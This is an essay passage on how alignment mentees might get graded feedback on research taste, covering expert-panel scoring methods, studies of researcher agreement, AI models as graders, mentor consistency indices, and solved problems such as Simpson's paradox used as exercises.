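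The credit for an answer is the number of panellists who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, which describes a test for urologists, gives an example with ten panellists. Six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. An answer of +1 therefore earns a student 6 ÷ 6 = 1 point, +2 earns 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, 0 earns 1 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.17, and any other answer earns nothing. The student's percentage is her total points divided by the number of items.

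A mentor could build a test like this for conceptual work. An item might present a published definition of "goal" and the claim that the definition is fatally flawed, then add that a river has a goal under this definition. Ten researchers would mark how much this information strengthens the claim, and mentees would then do the same. The method lets a mentee be slightly wrong, which suits a subject where experts differ in emphasis.

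But medical teachers don't agree on how to turn the panel's answers into marks. *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* compares several formulas. The table applies four of them to the same ten panellists, whose average answer is 1.2.

| Student's answer | Panellists who chose it | Share of most popular answer | Distance from most popular answer | Distance from average answer | Most popular answer only |
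|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 |
| +1 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

A student who thinks the information makes no difference gets 0.17 by the usual method and 0.75 by the next one. The methods diverge even more when the panel is split. If five panellists choose +1 and five choose −1, the usual method gives full marks for either answer, though they are opposites. Measuring the distance from the average gives full marks for 0, which no panellist chose. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing the tests, notes that the best scoring method is still debated. An alignment panel would probably split more often than a medical one, so the choice of scoring method would matter more.

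The deeper criticism is that the key consists of opinions. *Pain Management in Older Adults* describes a test whose key came from 13 geriatricians, and states that the scores measure agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard. Higher scores among more experienced doctors may not validate such a test, because those doctors may also have set the key. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, the cancer specialists of Quebec were both the most experienced group and the panel that set the key. Any answer a panellist gives earns some credit, so panellists tend to do well on their own test unless the scorers remove each member's answers from the key before marking that member.

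After taking the test, the urologists on the other panel pointed out items they found confusing or irrelevant, and the test's designers dropped 18 of them, leaving 97 on the test. Mentors could easily run the same check on an alignment test, which would at least stop mentees from losing marks over badly worded questions.

### Comparing reasons, and predicting another group

Gary Klein's ShadowBox training also uses an expert panel's answers, but it gives more weight to the panel's reasons. A trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each, she ranks a few options and writes down why. She then sees the experts' rankings and a summary of their reasons, and notes what she missed. The experts don't have to be in the room, so a mentor could collect their answers once and use them with many trainees.

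Klein and his colleagues tried this with American soldiers and marines, and judged success by how closely the trainees' rankings matched the experts'. That measure is reasonable when the experts have spent years finding out what happens after a bad decision. The conditions for trusting intuition that Klein worked out with Kahneman suggest much more caution when the experts have never received such feedback. In that case, a trainee whose rankings move towards the experts' has learned what the experts think, which may or may not be an improvement.

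Forecasters have a related method for questions that nobody will ever be able to check. In 2021, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two co-authors proposed reciprocal scoring, which puts forecasters into separate groups and scores each one on how close she comes to another group's median forecast. If the other group's median is 30 per cent and she says 40, her penalty is (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01. Since she can't talk to the other group, and its members are trying to predict her group's median, the most sensible strategy is usually to work out the true answer and trust the others to do the same. They first tested the method on questions that did eventually have answers, and the forecasters scored this way did about as well as those scored on the outcomes.

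That is better evidence than medicine's test has, since it checks the substitute against correct answers. But it comes from questions about events, where careful people with the same public information tend to reach similar estimates. In conceptual work, a forecaster might have good reason to put 90 per cent on a claim that she knows the other group considers fringe. If their median is 30 per cent, her honest answer gets a penalty of (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36, while repeating the conventional view gets none. The method works when the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to find the truth. Alignment researchers read many of the same authors, so they may find it easier to recall the common view than to work out what is true.

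### How far do alignment researchers agree?

All these methods need graders who agree reasonably well. A mentee doesn't learn much about her ideas from a grade if another researcher would have graded them differently. The closest test of Olah's exercise is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and its research fellowship.

The team recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to rate 135 research proposals, grouped in sets of three that addressed the same question. Four researchers rated each set. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from an AI model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores without hearing from the other pair.

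Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking two proposals on the same question, noting which one a researcher preferred, and checking whether the researchers in the other pair preferred it too. Random guessing would give 50 per cent agreement.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
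| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance about which proposal was better. No individual agreed with the others more than 61 per cent of the time. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. It helped only where a researcher still felt strongly confident afterwards, and the 68 per cent agreement in those cases comes from about sixty comparisons, so luck could easily have moved it by ten points in either direction.

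The team then built a benchmark from the judgements most likely to be reliable. They kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after discussion, including pairs on different questions, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the 135 proposals. Excluding seven ties, they estimate that other researchers agree with the label 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

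The 77 per cent may not be reliable. The team chose its filters after seeing that they raised agreement, and measured the result on the same judgements, which would tend to inflate it. Their way of comparing scores across questions probably lowers it a little, since some people mark more harshly than others. The labels also come mostly from two of the ten researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92, while four supplied none.

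The researchers also worked fast. They had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals alone and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. Critics objected that nobody can form a considered opinion in that time, and a side experiment with longer proposals partly supports them. Agreement was again about 50 per cent, and Baig and colleagues concluded that the reviewers would have needed more time as well as a discussion. A mentor who has been meeting someone for months knows far more about that person's idea than these reviewers did. But a mentor who rates a list of thirty ideas spends less than ten minutes on each, so the study is quite a fair test of the first half of Olah's exercise.

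Its main limitation for this question is its material. The proposals were for empirical research, the kind in which people run experiments on AI systems, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all of them. Researchers might agree more about ideas that a person had thought through, although model-written proposals can at least pass for the real thing. When the team entered two from an earlier system in a genuine selection round, nobody noticed, and one came 37th out of 74. (The other came last.)

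Researchers could well agree less about conceptual proposals. The team used an AI model to classify 129 disagreements from recordings of the discussions. In 17 per cent somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent somebody didn't know about earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. In 23 per cent the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, which an experiment might settle. In 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. One researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, her partner found the step too obvious to be interesting, and they agreed to disagree. Conceptual researchers would weigh these qualities differently just as often, and would rarely have an experiment to settle their disagreements about facts.

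### Grading arguments instead of ideas

Researchers seem to agree much more about whether an objection is good. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected short texts defending positions on topics such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics, along with critiques of them. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target is to the position, how much it weakens that target and whether its claims are correct. They reasoned that nobody can say whether utilitarianism is true, but people on both sides can often say whether an objection to it works.

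One of their texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but wrong, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique objects that the second premise contains the "ought", since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs. Three raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. A mentee could learn something from grades like these, particularly if she had found the first critique convincing.

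Most cases are less clear, so Cooper and colleagues tested their ratings on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated some. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings, with instructions to change a score only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. Each rater's scores were on average 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average before the discussion, and 0.06 to 0.07 away afterwards. Raters who held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true could still largely agree on how strong the critique was.

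Only three cases still had a gap of more than 0.3 between any two raters. In one, the raters disagreed about how to read the text, in another about how compelling an imagined example was, and in the third about whether the writer of the position had already allowed for the objection.

This is encouraging, but the final average includes each rater's own score, which makes the agreement look a little better than it is. The raters were also colleagues who had worked out the scoring rules together, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have given different results. Agreement was looser on the 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated, mostly without discussion, where their scores differed by 0.139 on average. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the percentages in TASTE, but the contrast is large, and it matches the earlier conclusion that finding flaws meets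 the conditions for practice better than judging which questions are worth pursuing. A mentor's grade on an objection therefore deserves much more trust than his grade on a research idea.

The collection could serve as practice material, since researchers can request access to it. A mentee would score a set of critiques, compare her scores with the recorded ones, and reread the texts wherever the two differ by a lot. But Emery Cooper rated almost every critique, so most of the recorded scores are one person's judgement. Also, the long critiques that the team wrote in their own style are nearly always strong, so she could match the recorded scores more closely just by learning to recognise that style.

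### AI models as graders

A mentor has an hour a week, while an AI model can grade a hundred ideas in a morning. If the model's grades were good, trainees could get as much feedback as they need.

AI models are poor graders of research ideas so far. Baig and colleagues tested several models on their 92 pairs of proposals. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the proposal that researchers preferred 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Each model's figure is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, and the other models did about as well as guessing. Some models gave noticeably different answers when the order of the two proposals was reversed. Critics pointed out that the people had discussed their judgements and the models had not, so the fairer comparison is between a model and a pair of researchers who have talked. This is true, but the 60 per cent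 matters most to a mentee who wants a grader.

TastyBench, an earlier benchmark that Baig and colleagues mention, replaces expert opinion with citations. It takes 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by trial and error, and ranks them by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. AI models then read summaries without the results and judge which of two projects is more promising. The leading models of late 2025 were all about equally bad at reproducing the ranking. Citations are a real outcome that no mentor decides, so a mentee could try the same exercise on old papers. But they partly measure fashion and fame, and a famous researcher can bring about the success he predicts, much like the typhoid doctor. Every paper in the set also had at least 20 citations, so nobody practising on it would see the ideas that failed completely.

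Models do better at grading arguments, as one would expect if the task is clearer. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia an overall score of 0.9. By August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues had enlarged the collection to 1,461 critiques and combined it with two other tests in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. One checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

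Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge of arguments would score only about 85 on their collection and about 91 on the whole index, because human raters disagree and their ratings are therefore noisy. The same limit applies to anyone who practises against the ratings, so a mentee who scored close to 85 on the collection would have little more to learn from its ratings.

The more useful finding for a mentee is that a model can grade new critiques fairly accurately if it first sees the scoring rules and several rated critiques of the same text. She could write her own objection to one of the texts and have a score within a minute, nearly as fast as the violinist hears a wrong note. She would still have to check that the model had understood her objection.

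### Checking whether a mentor is consistent

Before relying on a mentor's grades, a mentee can at least check whether the mentor gives the same work the same grade each time. David Weiss and James Shanteau built a measure for this from an idea of the statistician William Cochran. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index assumes that an expert must tell different cases apart and treat the same case the same way twice. It divides the variance between a judge's ratings of different items by the variance between the judge's repeated ratings of the same item.

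Suppose two mentors each grade four ideas, and grade them again a month later after forgetting their first grades.

| Idea | First mentor | Second mentor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| C | 3, 3 | 4, 6 |
| D | 6, 5 | 6, 5 |

The first mentor's average grades for the four ideas are 8, 5.5, 3 and 5.5, and their mean is 5.5. The squared distances from that mean are 6.25, 0, 6.25 and 0, which add up to 12.5. The variance between ideas is this sum multiplied by 2, the number of ratings per idea, and divided by 3, one less than the number of ideas, which gives 2 × 12.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 8.33. The variance within ideas is half the squared difference between each idea's two grades, averaged over the four ideas: (0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.25. The index is 8.33 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 33.

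The second mentor's averages are 5.5, 5.5, 5 and 5.5, so he barely separates the ideas, and the variance between ideas is 0.125. His repeated grades for the same idea differ a lot, and the variance within ideas is (4.5 + 0.5 + 2 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 1.875. His index is 0.125 ÷ 1.875 ≈ 0.07. A mentee who relied on his grades would be responding to noise, since idea A fell from best to worst in a month though nobody had changed it. A mentor who gives nearly everything a 7 would also score low, because his grades don't show her which idea is better.

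A low index can rule a mentor out, but a high one doesn't show that his taste is good. A third mentor could have exactly the reverse of the first one's taste, giving A two 3s, B a 6 and a 5, C two 8s and D a 5 and a 6. The distances between his grades are the same as the first mentor's, so his index is also 33. At least one of the two must have terrible taste, but the index doesn't show which. A mentor who graded ideas purely by how many equations they contained would also get a high index.

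The mentor's consistency with himself is still worth calculating, because it takes little effort and needs no correct answers. The mentee should mix the old ideas with new ones and leave several weeks between the two rounds, so that the mentor doesn't know he has seen them before. Four ideas are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real test would need perhaps twenty, since one memorable idea can make anyone look consistent.

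### Learning the mentor's mistakes

If a mentee practised Nanda's exercise with the third mentor every week, her predictions would get steadily better. She would feel that she was learning, and she would be by the only available measure, but she would also be acquiring terrible taste.

Baig and colleagues saw something similar when they gave some AI models a researcher's past scores and comments and asked them to predict her preferences on new proposals. Some models became more accurate, but their explanations suggested that they had mainly learned her habits. According to one explanation, she rarely strayed from a score of 3, marked down projects that relied on artificial data and saved her few 4s for work on real security problems. These facts help predict her scores but are little help in judging what makes a proposal good.

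A human mentee can do the same without noticing, and she has stronger reasons to, since her mentor may decide whether she gets a job. Olah's note quotes Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher who says that most of his errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that his best work was often what everybody had first called useless. The note also quotes a researcher who advises students to ignore their advisers entirely. Olah thinks there is a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and wasted three years usually don't tell the story, while those who were right do. He also suspects that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own direction from the start.

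The mentee can reduce the danger by asking for reasons along with grades, as Klein's trainees do. TASTE offers some support for this. When Baig and colleagues averaged the scores that two researchers gave before talking, agreement with the other pair was 57 per cent, no better than the 59 per cent for confident individuals. After the two researchers talked, agreement was 68 per cent. The numbers are small, but they suggest that researchers gain something from each other's reasons that averaging scores does not capture.

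She can also ask her mentor how confident he is and ignore every grade he isn't sure about, but this works against the purpose of the exercise. In TASTE, fewer than one in five of the comparisons after discussion came with strong confidence, and the rest were no better than guessing. A mentee who collects 100 ratings and discards the unreliable ones may have 20 left, each of which required a conversation. That is still several times more feedback than she would get from finished projects, but well short of orders of magnitude more.

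The best remedy for constant errors is a second mentor who is unlikely to share them. Two mentors from the same group probably share biases that averaging their grades would not remove. If one mentor overrates ideas from economics by 1 point and a mentor from a rival school underrates them by 0.6, their average is only 0.2 too high. Olah similarly tells researchers to look for neighbouring "schools" with different taste and to state the strongest version of their views. A researcher could ask someone who works on the mathematical theory of agents and someone who studies trained language models to grade the same ten ideas.

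The mentee should predict both mentors' grades before she sees them. She can predict one mentor's grades just by knowing his habits, but to explain why two intelligent people give the same idea a 3 and an 8, she has to understand what each of them is looking at and then decide for herself who is right. She should also write down her own grade, so that she can see over time whether she is forming her own view or just agreeing with whichever mentor she met last.

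Mentors from rival schools can still all make the same mistake, and consulting more of them won't expose it. Olah's second exercise helps a little because it doesn't depend on mentors. A researcher who keeps a list of her ideas will sometimes see somebody else try one, and she can compare the result with what she and her mentors expected. Olah admits that it can be uncomfortable for a researcher to see someone else publish her idea, but she gets feedback without doing the work herself.

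## Can solved problems serve as graded exercises?

If every mentor makes the same mistake, a learner will only discover it by checking her work against something other than a mentor's opinion, such as the answer to a solved problem. A mentor picks a question that once confused capable people but now has an answer the relevant field accepts. He hides the answer, the learner works on the question as if it were still open, and then she compares her answer with the accepted one. She can find out the same day whether she was right, while the people who first faced the question may have waited decades.

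The comparison can also expose confusions she didn't suspect, as when she is sure of her answer to an old problem and it turns out to be wrong.

### Physics puzzles with a confidence target

Raemon tried this in 2023 with *Thinking Physics*, a textbook that puts the questions before the theory. Each page describes a physical situation and asks the reader to choose what happens next from several options. A typical question of this sort is whether the hole in a metal plate gets bigger or smaller when the plate heats up. It gets bigger, because every distance in the plate grows in the same proportion, including the distance across the hole. Many people say smaller, because they picture the metal expanding into the hole.

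In *Exercise Solve Thinking Physics*, Raemon tells the learner to work on a problem until she is 95 per cent confident, a rough proxy for having no major confusion left. She writes down a probability for every option before looking at the answer. Otherwise, he warns, she may have only a vague sense that one of them is probably right, and afterwards she won't be able to say clearly that she got it wrong. The probabilities she gave the other options also show how far off she was. If the answer is C, a learner who gave C 35 per cent was on the right track, while one who gave it 2 per cent had a badly mistaken picture.

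He also aimed to predict which concept the puzzle was meant to teach. For the hole in the plate, that concept is uniform expansion, and someone could easily answer "bigger" without thinking of it. This part of the regime comes closest to conceptual research, because the learner has to say which idea matters as well as what will happen.

Raemon alternated between training and testing. In training, he worked on a puzzle alone for at least 20 minutes, then with a friend for another 20, and then discussed how they could have solved it better. If he was stuck, he leaned towards looking at the answer, because struggling on taught him less and less. In testing, he worked without help, took several days per question if needed, and aimed to get every question right. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, he explains that he graded himself partly on whether his answer was right but mainly on whether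 he had learned something new about how to think. That learning may not carry over to open questions.

He had guessed that he could get significantly better in six to eight weeks. After about a week of practice during a two-week stint, he still got one of his five test questions wrong, but he believes he improved significantly.

Five questions are too few to show whether Raemon reached his goal of 95 per cent accuracy. Someone with that accuracy will get at least one of five questions wrong about 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), so he may already have reached it. Someone who gets only half of such questions right will still score four or five out of five about 19 per cent of the time. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a score of four out of five runs from 28 per cent to over 99 per cent. Raemon reports no score from before the training, though a low one would not have helped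 much. If he had started with two out of five and the training had done nothing, he would still gain two or more questions by chance about a quarter of the time.

Raemon suggests that others who try the book aim to solve five random questions in a row without help. A person who is right 80 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of doing that. Lowering that chance below one in twenty would require fourteen questions in a row, which would take about a month at two days per question. Someone who is right 95 per cent of the time would still fail the longer test about half the time.

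He learned more from his one wrong answer than from his score. He knew that he was still confused about one part of the problem, but he was exhausted and his two weeks were nearly over, so he answered anyway. One question with an answer key is enough to reveal that a learner has ignored their own confusion, but it takes many more to show that they have stopped doing so.

### Papers and proofs as answer keys

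Some alignment researchers use published papers in the same way. They read the abstract, try to answer its question without reading the rest, then compare their attempt with the paper and note what they could improve and where they disagree. The supply of papers is almost unlimited, and many are on conceptual topics. But abstracts often give away the conclusion, so it helps if someone else cuts the text off after the question.

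*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is a convenient example. Its abstract begins by describing traditional models of rational action, which treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment, able to model it in every detail, and with no need to reason about itself. A learner could stop there and list what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it acts on. She would then read that such an agent has to use models small enough to fit inside the world they describe, and has to reason about itself as one more physical object. Demski and Garrabrant add that its environment is no longer a function that takes actions as input from outside.

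If she missed the point about small models, she has learned something. If she found a difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant don't mention, she can't tell whether it is a discovery or a mistake. A published paper gives only one team's answer, which the rest of the field may not accept, and Demski and Garrabrant call theirs an informal survey of obstacles. The abstract exercise is therefore more like predicting a mentor's view than checking a physics answer.

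Mathematics exercises have much more reliable answer keys. In 2018, the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant published *Fixed Points*, a sequence with about 30 exercises and some examples of how fixed-point theorems are used in research on the theory of agents. A fixed point of a function *f* is an input *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose an official forecasts that a share *x* of a town will attend a festival, and people change their plans after reading the forecast. If the actual turnout is *f*(*x*), the forecast is accurate only when *x* is a fixed point. An agent faces a similar problem when it predicts its own behaviour, or the behaviour of another agent that is predicting it.

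In the opening problem of Garrabrant and Eisenstat's *Topological Fixed Point Exercises*, the learner colours each point on a path of several edges blue or green, with the leftmost point blue and the rightmost green. She has to show that an odd number of edges have ends of different colours. From left to right, the colour changes at each such edge, and since it starts blue and ends green, it must change an odd number of times.

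This fact helps to find an accurate forecast. We can mark points along the line from 0 to 1, blue where the turnout would exceed the forecast and green where it would fall short. Unless 0 or 1 is already accurate, the left end is blue and the right end is green, so two neighbouring points must differ in colour. As the points get closer together, such pairs close in on an accurate forecast, provided that a small change in the forecast never makes the turnout jump.

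A learner can check a proof like this line by line, and two mathematicians will rarely disagree about whether it works. Grades for research ideas are much less reliable, since experienced researchers agreed on them barely more often than chance. But Garrabrant presents the exercises as preparation for research, and they tell the learner exactly what to prove. A learner who wants to practice framing needs problems where people once argued about what the question was.

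### Simpson's paradox, worked as an exercise

A mentor gives the learner this table of results for two treatments for kidney stones and asks which one the next patient should have.

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded more often than a keyhole operation on small stones and on large stones, but the keyhole operation succeeded more often overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson's 1951 paper. The data come from Charig and colleagues (1986), *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, which counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. The example became well known among doctors after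 Julious and Mullee (1994) discussed it in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*. Nickerson and Brown (2019) give the counts by stone size in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*.

The mentor should hold back the names of the treatments and how doctors chose between them until the learner asks. Her questions will show him how she is framing the puzzle.

She may first suspect an arithmetic mistake and find none. Then she might ask how A's overall rate can be lower than B's when its rates for small and large stones are both higher. Each overall rate is a weighted average of those two rates, and the weights differ between A and B. Three quarters of A's patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, but fewer than a quarter of B's did. So A's overall rate is close to its rate for large stones, and B's is close to its rate for small ones.

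This explains how the numbers fit together, but not which treatment to recommend. If the learner uses the split table when she knows the stone's size and the overall figures when she doesn't, she will recommend A for a small stone, A for a large stone and B for a stone she hasn't measured. This is absurd, since every stone is either small or large, so she needs a better question than "which figures are right?"

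One that works is "what would happen if the same patients all had A, or all had B?" Of the 700 patients, 357 (51 per cent) had small stones and 343 (49 per cent) had large ones. Applying each treatment's success rates to that one mixture gives:

- everyone has A: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 ≈ 0.83
- everyone has B: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 ≈ 0.78

After reweighting, A leads by about five points, almost exactly reversing the raw figures. *Causal Confirmation Measures* uses the same reweighting and also favours A.

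The learner can make this calculation only if doctors found the stone's size when the patient arrived and considered it when choosing a treatment. To check, she has to ask how they chose. *Confounding*, a note on the website of the machine learning researcher Léon Bottou, explains that doctors tried to avoid open surgery because of its risk of complications, except for patients with very large stones. So they used the keyhole operation for the easier cases.

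The mentor now keeps every number but changes the story. The columns show the patient's blood pressure after treatment instead of stone size, with "low" replacing "small" and "high" replacing "large", and doctors assigned the treatments at random. B left 270 of its 350 patients with low blood pressure, while A left only 87, and patients with low pressure recovered more often. Comparing only patients with the same pressure would hide the main way B helps, so the right choice is now B, based on the overall figures.

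The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, therefore holds that the question is causal, not statistical. The same data call for opposite decisions depending on what caused what, so no calculation on the data alone can show which is correct. He also thinks people find the reversal hard to believe because they read "83 per cent of B's patients recovered" as a statement about what B does. Their intuition about actions is right. An action that makes success more likely in every group must make it more likely overall, as long as it doesn't change how many people are in each group. So no drug can help men, help women and harm people in general. The numbers look like evidence of such a drug only because the two treatments went to different sorts of patients.

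Pearl's rule for choosing between the tables uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. One should split the data by a third factor if the treatment does not affect that factor and the factor blocks every indirect route from treatment to recovery that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. Stone size meets both conditions, because the treatment does not affect it and the only such route runs from treatment back to size and then to recovery. Blood pressure fails the first condition because the treatment changes it.

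### Grading the framing apart from the answer

A learner who says "A, because it wins in both groups" gives the accepted answer for the kidney stones, but the same reasoning gives the wrong answer in the blood pressure story. A mentor who marked only the kidney stone answer would not notice the faulty reasoning. Pearl argues in his paper that anyone who claims to have resolved a paradox must explain why people find it surprising, say in which situations it can and can't arise, and identify the right choice and prove that it is right. These three requirements can serve as a marking scheme, and the table applies them to some imaginary responses.

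| Response | Answer | Explains the surprise | Says when it can arise | Justifies the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A, because it wins in both groups." | Right | No | No | No |
| "B, because 350 patients are better evidence than 80." | Wrong | No | No | No |
| "The averages have different weights. I can't choose." | None | Partly | Partly | No |
| "If doctors chose by stone size, A. I'd need to know whether they did." | Conditional | Partly | Partly | Yes |

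The last learner has not committed to an answer, but her framing is much the best because she identified the missing fact that would settle the matter. The mentor can check his opinion of a framing by changing the story and seeing whether the framing still leads to the right choice. If it does not, the framing was worse than it looked, even if people like it.

A framing can work for the first two cases and fail on a third. For example, a learner might conclude from the cases above that she should split by anything that happened before treatment. This rule fails if clinics refer some patients to a specialist before treatment, either because they live near the hospital or because they are frail. Living near the hospital affects which treatment they get, and frailty affects whether they recover. Among the referred patients, those who live far away are more likely to be frail, because they must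 have been referred for one reason or the other. Splitting by referral would therefore create a link between treatment and recovery that has nothing to do with whether the treatment works. Pearl uses a case with this structure to show that timing is the wrong criterion.

He also proposes a guessing game that can supply such cases indefinitely. A challenger invents a causal story and generates data that show a reversal. The analyst hears the story, draws the diagram and guesses whether the split or the combined data give the right answer. The challenger then simulates a randomised trial on the invented population to check the guess. In a more elaborate version, the analyst accounts for five factors one after another, and the correct answer switches between the split and the combined data at each step.

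A learner could play several rounds in an hour with accurate feedback on each, which is about as close as conceptual work can get to the violinist's conditions. But she would be practising the use of a framing that Pearl and others had already worked out, and she would never have to decide whether to draw a causal diagram at all.

### Learners who already know the answer

Anyone who has taken a good statistics course has met Simpson's paradox, and anyone else can get the answer from an AI assistant in seconds. Raemon's rule for his puzzles, which allows no internet and no help except from a partner, stops learners from looking up answers but not from remembering them. The mentor can ask the learner beforehand whether she recognises each problem, and leave the ones she does out of her score.

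The teacher can also disguise the problem by changing the setting. Nickerson and Brown mention that Alaska Airlines had a better punctuality record than America West Airlines in each of five cities, but America West had the better record overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) adds a case from American schools. Average scores on a college admission test rose between 1992 and 2002, but fell among students at each letter grade from A+ to C. Schools had started giving higher grades, so each grade lost its best students to the one above. A learner who had memorised "always trust the groups" would wrongly conclude that students were getting worse.

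Disguising a solved problem is a good way to test whether a learner can use an idea, but it can't make her unlearn it. Each solved problem gives her only one chance to work her own way out of the confusion. The best-read mentees will already know how most of the famous ones were resolved, so a mentor needs obscure problems from other fields, which take time to find and understand.

### Hindsight and the hint that an answer exists

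After a learner has seen Pearl's framing, she may find it hard to believe that anyone missed it, and she may remember her own attempt as closer to it than it was. She should therefore write down her framing in a sentence or two, along with her probabilities, before she sees Pearl's. The record stops her from misremembering, but she can still read the accepted framing into a vague sentence. Someone else should therefore compare her framing with the accepted one, preferably someone who doesn't know which attempts are hers.

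Hindsight can also make the mentor mark too harshly. It may help him to recall how long the experts took. Simpson noticed in 1951 that the sensible reading of a table depended on the story behind it. By Pearl's count, only two articles in the statistical literature before the 1990s connected Simpson's reversal with causes. Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick wrote one of them in 1981. They showed that the same data could require opposite decisions, but they decided against using the language of causation, now the usual framing, because the concept did not seem well defined.

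The learner also has the advantage over Lindley and Novick of knowing that there is an answer. *On Really Trying* quotes a story by the computer scientist Manuel Blum about Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. As a boy, Shannon was stuck on a jigsaw puzzle when his brother walked past and said he could tell Shannon something. The brother said nothing more, but Shannon solved the puzzle. Blum concludes that you can always give yourself this hint, but a researcher who tells herself that there is an answer may be wrong.

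Solved problems are also a selected set. They are the confusions that somebody managed to resolve, often by finding a neat distinction, and a learner who practises only on them may come to expect such a distinction everywhere. She also never practises deciding that a question is hopeless. A mentor can counter this by mixing in unsolved questions and versions that have no solution, and asking her to estimate how likely each is to have an answer. Pearl's framework makes the unsolvable versions easy to build, since in some causal structures neither the split nor the combined data give the right answer. The mixture removes the hint that every exercise has an answer, but the mentor can mark her estimates only for questions whose status he knows. For the open ones, he can again offer only an opinion.

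### More than one good framing

An answer key can be out of date. In 1934, the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel put a reversal of this kind in an exercise for logic students. A teacher marking it then could have checked the arithmetic but had no worked-out causal account to mark it against. A student who objected that the real question was what could be inferred about causes from the numbers would probably have received no credit, because that account came about sixty years later.

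Philosophers still dispute part of the answer. Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and his co-authors (2011) imagine two bags of marbles. In each bag, the proportion of red marbles is higher among the big marbles than among the small ones. In the two bags combined, it may be higher among the small ones. People find this surprising too, although the example involves no treatment, so they conclude that the explanation of the surprise cannot be causal and must concern mistaken beliefs about ratios. Only 12 per cent of the university students they surveyed saw that the ratios in the groups don't by themselves determine which ratio is larger in the whole.

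Pearl regards such cases as arithmetical curiosities that stop surprising people after a few examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Bandyopadhyay and his co-authors never identify the mistake people are making, but it leaves the source of the surprise as an open question for psychologists. It is much firmer that the doctor's choice depends on causes. A mentor can therefore mark the learner's choice against a key, but should assess her explanation of the surprise as he would any contested argument.

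Other good framings don't mention causal diagrams. *Confounding* frames the problem as finding what stays the same when doctors change their habits. The chance of success given a patient's condition and a treatment should stay the same, but the mixture of patients who get each treatment will change, so one should look for figures that don't depend on the mixture. A learner who found this framing would reach the right choice by a different route. *Confounding* also points out that stone size may not be the only factor that matters. If experienced surgeons were more available for some operations than others, the conclusion could reverse again. A learner who refuses to choose A for that reason deserves credit.

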